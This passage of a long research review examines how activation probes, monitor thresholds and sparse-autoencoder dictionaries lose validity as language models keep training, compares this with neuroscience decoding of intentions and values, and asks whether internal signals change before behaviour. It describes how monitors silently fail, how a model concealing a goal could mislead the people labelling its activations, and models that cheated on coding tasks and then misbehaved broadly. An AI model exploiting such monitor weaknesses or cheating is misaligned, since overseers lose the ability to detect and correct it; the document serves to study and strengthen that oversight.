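Some information also remains readable through long training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fitted probes that predict how well a model will do on test questions. A probe fitted to the Apertus-8B model at step 400,000 still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. The probe's design mattered, since the AUC of a different kind of probe, tested on another model, fell from 0.67 to 0.56. However, these probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, which is very different from reading its values.

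A probe can also keep detecting information after the model has stopped using it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming. The model's accuracy at recalling information from a demanding prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but refitted probes found that information about as well as before. The researchers caution that failing to detect a trend doesn't prove there was none. If the same happened to a goal, a refitted probe would still find it after the model had begun to act on something else.

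### Finding where a concept has moved

Swapping the first two neurons in the three-neuron example made the shutdown probe fail. An inspector who doesn't know about the swap can discover it by running the same messages through the old and new networks. A message that used to produce (1.8, 0.9, 1.2) now produces (0.9, 1.8, 1.2). With enough of these pairs, she can use regression to find the rule that converts new activations back into old ones, which here is to swap the first two numbers. Once she applies the rule, the old probe gives the message its original score of 4.8. She doesn't need labels showing which messages announce a shutdown.

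This method, called realignment, repaired Duan's monitors. Duan's standard for success was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, and the typical monitor for personal information was still slightly above 0.70 before any repair. But realignment returned those monitors to about 0.86, where they had started. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that each combined activations from different prompts, the monitors got much worse. The method therefore depends on a real correspondence between the old and new activations.

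Realignment can also restore a probe that has failed completely. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training in all six pairs of probe and model. In the two-cloud example, that would take a turn of almost 90 degrees. An affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the activations, restored the probes in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone recovered only about half of what they had lost. Full recovery also required stretching or otherwise distorting the representation in roughly 16 to 64 directions, so training had done more than rotate it.

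Developers who monitor a model during training would therefore have to realign their probes often. But none of this training targeted the probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a probe used as a training target can become invalid unless researchers keep refitting it.

### The right order and the wrong alarm

AUC measures only whether positive cases score higher than negative ones. An activation monitor also has a threshold, and it can go wrong even if the ranking stays perfect. Suppose harmless prompts have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. If an update shifts every score by the same amount and the threshold stays fixed, the results are:

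| Shift in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

Shire and Kim found very similar failures in public models. They fitted probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a later version. In the worst false-alarm case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, an update from one version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter assistant to the next cut the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught from 74% to 37%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006 in any of the 18 cases, and all of them would have passed Duan's criteria.

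The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases, which were mostly updates from a base model to an assistant. In the next nine, mostly updates to existing assistants, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two sets also used different data and prompt formats, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update. Their probes averaged activations over the whole prompt instead of reading the last position, which fits the finding that probes within a text keep their ranking well.

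Developers can correct a shifted threshold by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the threshold that again flags 1% of them. In the first nine cases, this brought the false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Shire and Kim describe another study in which it worked only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to check the original threshold. A stored set might become out of date if the model started to do unfamiliar kinds of work.

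Resetting a threshold can't restore lost separation between harmful and harmless prompts. If the averages in the example were only 1.5 apart, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts would catch about 20% of harmful ones. Realignment can restore the ranking but leave the threshold wrong. When Shire and Kim realigned activations by regression, the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. When they used only rotation, it was off by that much in 13. Developers would therefore have to realign the probe and then reset its threshold.

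They would also have to notice the problem first. Shire and Kim propose comparing the mean and spread of a monitor's scores on stored harmless prompts before and after an update. In tests at many layers of the first set of models, this check flagged 92% of damaged monitors and passed 90% of undamaged ones. Checks based on AUC flagged only 2% of the damaged ones.

A monitor's confidence is a bad guide to whether it still works. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added artificial noise to the activations that a toxicity classifier reads. Its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was highly confident in 72% of its mistakes. The researchers say the noise turns an activation by about 1 degree, but by their formula for random noise, 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions would turn it by about 31 degrees. They acknowledge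 that real updates may change activations differently, so the experiment is better evidence about misplaced confidence than about how small an update could break a classifier.

### Feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder tracks many concepts at once, so it can become outdated in more ways than a single probe. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* used a sparse autoencoder with a fixed dictionary to follow a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 600 steps of training on mathematics. Of the features active at either the first or last checkpoint, 71.6% were active at both. If the same number of features were active at each checkpoint, about 83% of those active at the first were still active at the last.

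The overlap fell smoothly, and the largest changes were in late layers. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark a mathematical expression. Consistent with this, the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

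However, the smooth decline is weaker evidence of gradual change than it seems. About 86% of the growth in strengthened features happened in the first 50 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps, so they couldn't have seen a jump within that period. They also fitted the dictionary to activations from all the checkpoints together, which makes the checkpoints comparable but doesn't test how well a dictionary fitted before training would work afterward. And the dictionary left more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so other changes could have gone undetected.

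In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of a small Gemma model on different tasks and applied the original model's feature dictionaries to them unchanged. The activations barely seemed to change, with a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.96 or above (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). But the similarity between the lists of active features and their strengths in a late layer fell to 0.557 after 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and to 0.707 after training on refusals.

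Both measurements can be right. For example, the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because the large first number dominates. But if the dictionary has one feature for the second number and another for the third, each activation turns on a different feature. Some of the change Chopra measured may still be harmless swaps between features with similar meanings. Such swaps are likely in a dictionary with 262,144 entries, although he saw the same pattern in one with 16,384.

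Refitting a dictionary repairs only some of the damage caused by further training of the model. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two models for five generations, each time on text that the previous generation had written. For comparison, they gave other copies the same amount of training on real text. The original dictionaries became less and less accurate at describing the models trained on model-written text, especially in the later layers of the larger model. Training the dictionaries further mostly restored their ability to reconstruct activations.

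In the smaller model, though, single features had become less informative. A probe that used all the features still worked, but one that used only the best few did worse than in the comparison model, even after the dictionary had been refitted. Gupte and colleagues' explanation is that different features can describe the same activations equally well, as in the picture-making system. Suppose one feature carries all the information about deception. If refitting replaces it and a neighbour with two features that each carry half, reconstruction is just as good, but an inspector who watches a single "deception" feature sees less. The larger model showed no consistent loss of this kind. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the old labels still apply, so someone has to check each feature's label.

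### What realignment takes for granted

Realignment can repair a probe or feature dictionary only if the old concept still exists in the new model. Dingeto produced a case in which it didn't. One of his training objectives pushed a model's activations towards what another network could reconstruct from a written description of them. This removed details of the text that probes had been able to read, and refitted probes couldn't find them either. The model still predicted text as well as before, so its ordinary performance didn't reveal the loss. A change of ontology could cause a subtler failure, because once a concept has split in two, there is no longer a single direction for the map to recover.

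The successful repairs involved much milder changes. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often draw on abilities a model already has. In one experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a model learned to solve 29 problems it had previously got wrong, but the original model could solve all 29 if it had 64 attempts at each. It isn't surprising that most old features still describe a model that has become more reliable at something it could already do. This is little evidence that they would describe a model that has begun to think in a new way.

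Realignment also needs matched examples. Developers who keep the old model can run the same text through both versions, but the two models' activations may not represent the same things. For example, the new model's activations on a difficult theorem might represent a plan for proving it, while the old model's do not. Regression would then match that plan to whatever the old model represented instead. The old probe can still score every new activation converted by the resulting map, but the scores may be meaningless.

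The examples must include the concept that developers want to monitor, but they don't need labels. In the three-neuron example, if the first neuron is inactive for every message in the comparison, the inspector can't tell where its signal has moved. To realign a deception probe, developers would need situations in which both models represent deception, but the new model might deceive people in ways that the old one couldn't have represented. Developers could test the map on held-out pairs, but a good average fit wouldn't guarantee that it had preserved a rare concept. Similarly, good reconstruction didn't guarantee informative features in Gupte and colleagues' smaller model.

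Updating probes and feature dictionaries often would help if the model changed gradually. Neighbouring checkpoints should share most of their concepts, so developers could realign their tools in small steps, much as researchers recalibrate brain decoders when neural signals drift. Christiano proposed something similar in his reply to Soares, where the reporter changes along with the model. Simple motives from early in training might also survive a larger change, as hunger did in humans, and a realigned probe might still detect them.

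It is harder to see how realignment would work for a system that became more capable by reading its own notes. Its weights would stay the same, so developers would have no old and new model to compare. They could run the same question with and without the notes, but the notes would change what the system was processing, so the two sets of activations would not be matched.

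## What decoding human intentions and values shows

Neuroscientists decoded intentions from brain activity years before anyone fitted a probe to a large language model. Their decoders are often linear classifiers like those probes, and their subjects can usually confirm afterwards what they intended, so this work is a useful guide to how much such readings can reveal and how long they remain valid.

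Neuroscientists can decode some choices from brain activity, such as whether someone has decided to press the left or right button. They have also found activity that tracks how much an offer, such as $40 next month, is worth to someone. They have learned very little from brain activity about lasting traits such as patience, although these are closest to what an inspector would want to know about an AI.

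### Add or subtract

In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) asked eight people to decide secretly whether to add or subtract two numbers. The numbers appeared after a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds. Two seconds later, the participants saw four possible answers in random positions, including the correct sum and difference, and their choice revealed which task they had prepared. They couldn't have planned a hand movement during the delay because they didn't know where the answers would be.

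The researchers recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. A classifier identified the intended task with 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, from the pattern of activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The overall level of activity was the same for both intentions, so only the pattern distinguished them.

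Once people started the calculation, decoding accuracy in this region fell to chance, and the intention became readable from a region further back. In Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, Haynes explains that the brain has to copy a plan from one region to the other to carry it out. Someone monitoring only the first region would have lost track of the intention just as the person acted on it.

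### Seconds before the decision

A year later, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, by Soon, Brass and colleagues, looked for signs of a choice before people knew they had made it. Twelve participants watched letters that changed every half second and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. In almost 89% of cases, they placed the decision in the last second before the press. But activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, predicted the choice with about 60% accuracy about 7 seconds ahead, or up to 10 seconds after accounting for the delay in the blood oxygen response.

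In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and predicted choices with up to 57% accuracy. In a 2013 experiment, Soon's group asked people to choose between adding and subtracting, and predicted their choices with 60% accuracy up to 4 seconds before they were aware of deciding.

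People's earlier choices predict their next one about as well as brain scans do. In *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) ran both kinds of task with new participants and predicted each choice from the previous one alone, with 61.6% accuracy for the buttons and 64.1% for the arithmetic. Soon's group got 64% and 62% when it analysed its own participants' choices in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013).

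These predictions work because people who try to choose freely tend to avoid repeating themselves. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, give an example with ten choices between adding (A) and subtracting (S):

S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S

Although each option occurs five times, A is followed by S in three cases out of five, and S by A in three out of four. Someone who guessed the first choice and then always predicted a switch would be right 65% of the time on average. A brain decoder that picked up a trace of the previous choice could do equally well without detecting any intention.

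Lages and Jaworska don't think this is enough to dismiss the fMRI results. The decoder's accuracy rose as more time passed since the previous choice, whereas a fading trace of that choice would be expected to make it fall. Allefeld and colleagues also point out that the two kinds of accuracy aren't directly comparable, because the brain decoder used patterns estimated over whole runs of the experiment instead of single choices. For the same reason, 60% is not the chance of correctly predicting someone's next button press.

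Lages and colleagues recommend testing a decoder separately on the choices that follow each option. If someone switches 65% of the time, a decoder has to beat 65%, not 50%, to show that it adds any information. Soon and colleagues had screened 36 people for a balanced mixture of left and right presses, but a balanced sequence can still be predictable if the person tends to switch.

Other evidence suggests that the brain may prepare to act before it settles on a particular action. Jeay Bizot (2023) reports that when people decided spontaneously, preparatory brain activity began a second or more before they moved, but a classifier couldn't predict which option they would choose until just before the movement. The classifier may have missed an earlier signal, so this result doesn't show that the brain hadn't already chosen.

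The claim that the brain decides before the person is aware of it also depends on people correctly reporting when they decided. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (2013) questions those reports, because events after a movement can shift the time at which people think they decided to move.

Decoding is much more accurate close to the movement. In *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales*, Salvaris and Haggard (2014) trained 12 people to imagine hand movements, then decoded with over 83% accuracy, in less than a second, which hand they intended to move.

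| Study | What it predicted | From what | People analysed | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Add or subtract, after the decision | fMRI | 8 | 71% |
| Soon and colleagues | Left or right, about 7 seconds before the reported decision | fMRI | 12 | About 60% |
| Bode and colleagues | The same, with a stronger scanner | fMRI | 11 | Up to 57% |
| Lages and Jaworska | Left or right | Previous choice | 12 | 61.6% |
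| Lages and Jaworska | Add or subtract | Previous choice | 11 | 64.1% |
| Salvaris and Haggard | Left or right hand | Electrical brain rhythms | 12 | Over 83% |

### Imagined movements

Electrodes inside the brain record the activity of neurons directly. *Decoding motor imagery from the posterior parietal cortex of a tetraplegic human* (Aflalo, Kellis and colleagues, 2015) describes a paralysed patient with two arrays of tiny electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps plan movements. When the patient imagined moving a limb or the eyes, the neurons behaved much as they would during real movements. The researchers could decode where an imagined reach was heading.

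In *Decoding and geometry of ten finger movements in human posterior parietal cortex*, Guan, Aflalo and colleagues (2023) used brain implants to classify which finger two paralysed people were trying to move, over tens of sessions. *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals* reports that researchers using fMRI, which needs no implant, could tell which kind of movement people were about to imagine, even after controlling for eye movements and hand muscle activity.

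A brain–computer interface uses readings like these to control a cursor, a robotic arm or a virtual hand. Its decoder can be tested better than most, because the user knows what movement they intended and can see when the device does something else. But the decoder only identifies where the hand should go, and doesn't show why the user wants to move it there. A person reaching for a cup may want a drink or may be clearing the table, and the goal of the reach could be the same in both cases.

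### What an offer is worth

To study value, neuroscientists often ask people to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. They usually model the choices with a formula such as

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days, and k is a measure of the person's impatience. An offer of $40 in 30 days is worth $25 today to someone with a k of 0.02, who would therefore refuse $20 today and wait. It is worth only $16 to someone with a k of 0.05, who would take the $20.

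In 2007, Kable and Glimcher estimated each person's k from such choices, used it to calculate how much each offer was worth to that person, and looked for brain activity that rose and fell with that value. *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation* lists the experiment as an fMRI study of ten people and says the results suggested that the brain explicitly represents subjective value. The researchers tested for a correlation, so the study has no accuracy figure to compare with the 71% for hidden intentions.

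Later work has repeatedly found value signals in the same two regions: the ventral striatum, which lies deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* used two meta-analyses of this work, which combine results from many experiments, to choose in advance where to look for value signals in new participants. Value signals are therefore in reasonably consistent locations across people, even though their detailed patterns may differ.

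The signal also appears in more than one kind of choice. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* measured the difference in value between the option people chose and the one they rejected. As this difference grew, activity rose in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and fell in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, both in choices about delays and in choices about risks.

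These results combined choices people made for themselves with choices they made for someone else. An inspector who found the signal would therefore have to check whose preferences it reflected. The same problem arises with the chess program that tracks its opponent's plans.

*Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region* also provides some causal evidence. Researchers fitted a decoder to 24 people's ratings of faces and then used neurofeedback, which rewards people for producing brain activity that matches a target. People came to like faces more or less, depending on the target pattern. This suggests that training towards a decoder can change preferences as well as the decoder's reading, but the participants had no reason to deceive the decoder, and the training was brief.

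### Patience and other lasting values

In these experiments, k is the closest thing to a lasting value, because it describes how someone weighs the present against the future across many choices. But researchers calculate k from people's choices, not from their brain scans, and then use it to interpret the scans. Mazeika and colleagues' probes for language models' utilities also depend on behaviour, because the researchers first fitted those utilities to the models' answers.

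Even k isn't constant for a given person. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* studies how choices change when an offer gives the date of a later reward instead of the number of days until it arrives. People are typically more willing to wait when they see a date. If a person's k fell from 0.05 to 0.03 for this reason, the value of $40 in 30 days would rise from $16 to about $21, and they would refuse $20 today. An observer who saw the two choices but not the wording might think the person had become more patient.

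The experiment on the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, comes closer to intervening on patience. The researchers disrupted this region with magnetic pulses, and the effects on people's choices suggested that it helps them wait by keeping their attention on future rewards. But a temporary effect on choices about money is far from showing where someone's patience is, or whether that patience extends to raising children or learning the violin.

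Broader traits have been even harder to read. In 2022, Marek and others found that linking brain scans to differences between people in cognition or mental health usually takes thousands of participants, because the correlations are so small. Correlations this small are of little use for judging any one person. None of the experiments described here decoded what someone would pursue for its own sake, or detected a change in their values.

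### Words

In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues used fMRI to reconstruct stories people heard or imagined, and to describe silent films they watched. fMRI measures blood oxygen, which changes too slowly to follow individual words, so the decoder is designed to recover the meaning of a passage instead of its exact wording.

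In published notes on the work, Matuschak gives the decoder's word error rate as 0.92 to 0.94 but warns that this measure is misleading. It is the number of words that have to be replaced, deleted or inserted to turn the decoder's output into the original, divided by the number of words in the original. If the original is "the dog ran off" and the decoder produces "our puppy escaped", every word is wrong and the rate is 1, even though the meaning is preserved.

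This took a lot of data. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre points out that the study had only three participants, who each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner, and that the results still weren't always accurate.

More recent work tries to do without large scanners or long recordings from each person. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) combined data from 723 people who read or heard a total of five million words. The recordings used either EEG, which measures the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp, or MEG, which measures its magnetic fields. The researchers could decode some words absent from the training data, and performance kept improving with more data. MEG gave better results than EEG, and reading was easier to decode than listening. But participants were reading or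 hearing words the researchers had chosen, so the results don't show that the method could decode private thoughts.

*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) argues that EEG is too noisy to recover whole sentences directly. Its method first recovers a few words that carry the meaning, then builds a sentence around them. The result can be much more fluent than the evidence justifies. If the decoder recovers "doctor", "late" and "angry", the sentence could be "The doctor was angry because I was late" or "I was angry because the doctor was late", and the choice between them has to be based on something other than those three words. An AI system that turned another model's activations into plain English could create the same false impression of detail.

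### Inferring a thought from an active region

In 2006, Russell Poldrack warned against what he called reverse inference. Most brain-imaging experiments start with a known mental process, such as weighing up a reward, and find out which regions become active. Reverse inference goes in the other direction, from an active region to the process that supposedly caused it. It is unreliable when several processes activate the same region. By Bayes' rule,

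P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve reward and in 30% of other tasks. If half of all tasks involve reward, activity in the region means there is a 73% chance that the current task does. If only a tenth do, the chance is 23%. The region responds to reward equally strongly in both cases, but in the second, an observer who concluded from its activity that the person was thinking about a reward would usually be wrong.

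Soon and colleagues' interpretation of their experiment partly depends on reverse inference. They suggest that the brain first made the decision in the frontopolar cortex, then stored it in another region until the person became aware of it. They base this partly on the order in which the two regions became informative, and partly on earlier studies that linked these regions to planning and self-reflection. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* reviews many regions involved in choices about delayed rewards and finds no agreement on what each contributes.

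Decoders improve on simple reverse inference because researchers can measure how often a decoder is right, but the measured accuracy applies only to the alternatives in the experiment. Haynes and colleagues' classifier could choose only between addition and subtraction, so it would have given one of those answers even if someone had secretly planned to multiply. Probes for AI systems have the same limitation. Jiang and colleagues encountered a version of it when they tried to explain why readings on their value axis rose during evaluations.

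### Decoders that need the subject's help

Haynes cautioned in 2007 that his method would not lead to a general mind-reading machine, because researchers first have to observe people thinking the thoughts they want to detect. Tang and colleagues' decoder has the same requirement and works only for the person who supplied its training data. Doctrow adds in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that people could also deliberately prevent the decoder from reproducing the story they were hearing, either by naming animals or by silently telling themselves a different story.

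Participants also help by labeling their intentions honestly. In the arithmetic task, the answer a participant chooses serves as the label for whether they intended to add or subtract. A participant could have planned during the delay to add and then subtracted, and the researchers would have recorded the wrong intention for that trial. They had no reason to expect this, since no participant gained by it.

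Most of these studies therefore show what researchers can decode from willing people doing a familiar task. They are weaker evidence that researchers could detect an intention someone wants to hide. A decoder fitted to honest people's choices might still detect a hidden intention, but only if the brain represented it in the same way as an open one. Checking that would require an independent way to find out what the person really intended.

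### How long a decoder lasts

The brain can change how it represents a task even when the task and the behaviour stay the same. In a study published in 2017, Driscoll and others followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of mice for a month while the mice repeatedly navigated a virtual maze they had already learned. The relationship between each neuron's activity and the task was fairly stable on any one day but changed substantially over several weeks, as different neurons came to carry information about the mouse's position and which way it had to turn.

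Neuroscientists call this representational drift. A decoder that relied on particular neurons would go out of date, even though the mouse still knew the maze just as well. Driscoll and others found that the neuron population had similar statistical properties each day, which suggests that something more general than each neuron's role stayed the same.

In brain–computer interfaces, the electrodes may also shift slightly, and scar tissue may form around them, so a decoder can fail even if the neurons haven't changed. The usual remedy is recalibration, in which the user attempts a series of known movements and researchers refit the decoder to the new recordings. This again depends on the user's cooperation, and it takes time the user could have spent controlling the device.

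Some methods need less refitting because they rely on structure that many neurons share. Suppose two neurons respond to a planned reach with activations x + y and x − y, where x is how far right the hand should go and y is how far forward. For a reach with x = 3 and y = 1, the activations are 4 and 2. A decoder recovers x by averaging them and y by halving their difference.

Some months later, the electrodes pick up two other neurons, whose activations are 2x and y. The same reach now gives (6, 1), and the old decoder gets x = 3.5 and y = 2.5, which would send the cursor much too far forward. The plan still has the same two components. By comparing reaches to the same targets on both dates, researchers can work out how the new recordings correspond to the old ones and keep using the original decoder. Realignment of AI probes uses the same idea.

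Real recordings cover perhaps a hundred neurons, but much of their activity follows a smaller number of patterns in which many neurons become more or less active together. In 2020, Gallego and others studied these patterns in monkeys that had made the same kinds of reaches for up to two years. The neurons within range of the electrodes kept changing, and decoders that read them directly became much less accurate. After the researchers aligned the shared patterns across days, they could decode the movements reliably throughout that period.

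*Stability of motor representations after paralysis* followed a paralysed woman who controlled a virtual hand by trying to move her fingers. The relationships between the patterns of brain activity for different fingers stayed consistent over multiple sessions and resembled those in people who can move their hands. Similarities between these patterns caused some of the decoder's errors, so a different arrangement would have worked better with the device, but her brain had apparently kept the one from before her injury.

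### When the subject learns something new

The monkeys in the two-year study were performing a task they already knew. Learning could make a decoder obsolete more thoroughly, by changing the shared patterns themselves. Researchers have tested this by having animals learn something new.

Driscoll and others taught some of their mice additional associations between visual cues and turns. New patterns of activity appeared in neurons that already represented the maze, but the old representations didn't change much faster than before. An inspector who followed those neurons could have kept track of the old task but would have needed a new decoder for the new associations.

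In 2014, Sadtler and others used a brain–computer interface to control exactly what monkeys had to learn. The monkeys moved a cursor with their neural activity, and the researchers then changed how that activity affected the cursor. In a simplified case with two neurons whose activity always rises and falls together, a monkey can use a pattern it already has if the new rule moves the cursor up when both are active. It needs a pattern it has never produced if the cursor moves up only when one is active and the other isn't. In the actual experiment, which involved many more neurons, the monkeys could usually learn rules of the first kind within a day but made much less progress with the second.

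In 2019, Oby and others gave monkeys several days of practice with the harder kind of rule. As the monkeys improved, new patterns of neural activity emerged. A map from the old patterns to the new ones would have had no old patterns to match these to. This suggests that a realigned decoder is likely to keep working when the subject reuses existing patterns, as in much short-term learning, but may miss new patterns that emerge after longer learning.

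A monkey that learns to control a cursor differently has not acquired a new way of thinking. Soares's brain-scanning comparison concerns the invention of language and abstract concepts, a much larger change than any in these experiments. The experiments also did not test whether a decoder for something the animal wanted, such as juice, kept working as the animal became more skilled.

### Where the comparison with networks holds

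Networks are far easier to measure than brains. In Soon and colleagues' experiment, each fMRI reading combined the activity of all the neurons in a cube of tissue 3 millimetres wide, and the scanner took one image every two seconds. An implanted array records single neurons, but only a tiny sample of them. Developers can record every activation in a network exactly. Many brain decoders may therefore fail because of poor measurements, which would give no reason to expect similar failures in networks. But if a network probe does fail, developers can't attribute the failure to poor measurements.

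Another advantage is that developers can reset a network to the same state before each run, so that no run affects the next. People remember their last choice, which is why Lages and Jaworska could predict choices from earlier ones without measuring brain activity. But when an AI agent can see its earlier actions during a long task, a probe for what it intends to do next might detect only what it did last. Developers would have to test the probe separately for each previous action, as Lages and colleagues recommend.

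Drift in a brain is closer to what happens to a network during training, since a network with fixed weights doesn't drift in the same way. In the Pythia models, attention heads changed roles during training while performance stayed fairly steady.

Intervening is also easier in a neural network than in a brain. Researchers can disrupt a brain region with magnetic pulses or train people to produce certain patterns of brain activity, but they can't replace one pattern with another in every neuron and leave everything else unchanged. Activation patching lets them do this in a network, so they could test whether a pattern that seems to represent a goal has the same effect in many different situations.

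Neuroscientists can also use findings from one brain to guide their search in another. Aflalo and colleagues knew where to put their electrodes partly because earlier research on monkeys had shown that the posterior parietal cortex represents planned movements. Meta-analyses can guide a search for value signals because human brains are similar enough that a signal's location in one suggests where to look in another. Successive checkpoints of one model are also similar, probably more so than two people's brains, but findings from them may not carry over to a model with a new architecture. Knowing the anatomy doesn't remove the need for data from each person, as Tang and colleagues' decoder shows.

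The greatest difference between decoding people's intentions and decoding a model's goals is how far the labels can be trusted. Neuroscientists can ask people which letter they saw when they decided, how much they like a face, or which finger they are trying to move, and generally believe the answers. Developers can record a model's activations without its cooperation, but a model that conceals its goal can mislead them about how to label those activations.

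Developers can get reliable labels for a model's goals by planting a goal in it, which would be unethical to do to a person. But a decoder fitted to planted goals may fail on goals they did not plant, much as a decoder fitted to volunteers' brain activity may fail on someone with something to hide.

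## Whether internal signals change before behaviour does

A probe is useful as an alarm only if it responds before a model begins to misbehave, because once misbehaviour begins, ordinary tests could detect it just as early. The lead time is the gap between the first reliable internal sign of a change and its first sign in behaviour. Researchers have measured lead times for several abilities and, more recently, for cheating. The clearest case is a tiny network that learned to add.

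### A solution that forms before it shows

Some networks memorize their training examples, perform badly on everything else for a long time, and then quite suddenly learn to generalize. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to 0 after 112. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of those correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%.

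The researchers worked out how the finished network adds. It treats each number as an angle, as on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, moving the hand forward 7 hours and then 8 leaves it at 3, which is 7 + 8 modulo 12. To add a and b, the network gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is a frequency. The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible value, but some wrong answers come close. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is only 1 short of 113. The network therefore combines five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

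Knowing this method, the researchers could define two progress measures, which track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the network's error when its output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general method starts to work. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when the researchers remove those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. The measures divide training into three phases:

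| Epochs | Inside the network | On unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training pairs and doesn't use the five frequencies | High error |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | High error |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It sheds the memorized answers | Error suddenly falls |

The general method was therefore forming for up to 8,000 epochs before it improved the network's answers to unseen pairs. Training penalized large weights, which eventually removed the memorized solution because the general method needs less weight. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never grokked.

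A new goal might form in the same way, alongside an old one that still controls behaviour, which would give an inspector time to find it. But the progress measures depend on the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified in the finished network, so at epoch 3,000 nobody would have known which frequencies to keep. An observer could have tracked the total size of the weights, which was already falling, but this wouldn't have shown what was forming. The researchers also said they had no general way to predict when such a transition would happen.

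Barez and colleagues describe two similar findings in language models. In 2024, Chen and others found that models trained to fill in missing words developed attention heads that link grammatically related words before they improved on a grammar test. Suppressing the heads delayed the improvement, which suggests that the heads helped to cause it. In 2025, Zucchet and others found that circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, just before it improved rapidly.

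Barez and colleagues give the order of events in these cases but not the number of steps between them, so it is unclear whether developers would have had time to act. The grammar heads also appeared during a sharp drop in the loss, so someone watching only the loss would have noticed a change. Induction heads give even less warning, because they form in the same stretch of training as the ability they support.

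### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Betley and others used the name "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, Anthropic models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated settings. Emergent misalignment is a useful test case for value drift because the misbehaviour extends well beyond the training data, and because researchers can produce it on purpose and save checkpoints as it develops.

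A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Chen, Arditi and others for deriving these vectors automatically from a written description of the trait. When fine-tuning changed a model's character, the change correlated strongly with a shift in its activations along the matching vector. This correlation shows that the vector tracks the trait, but not that the activations changed before the behaviour did.

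Developers can also use the vectors before fine-tuning starts to find training data likely to produce a trait. They can score each example along the vector, much as the shutdown probe scored messages, and remove those with high scores. They could also steer the model along the vector during fine-tuning, which limits how much of the trait it acquires.

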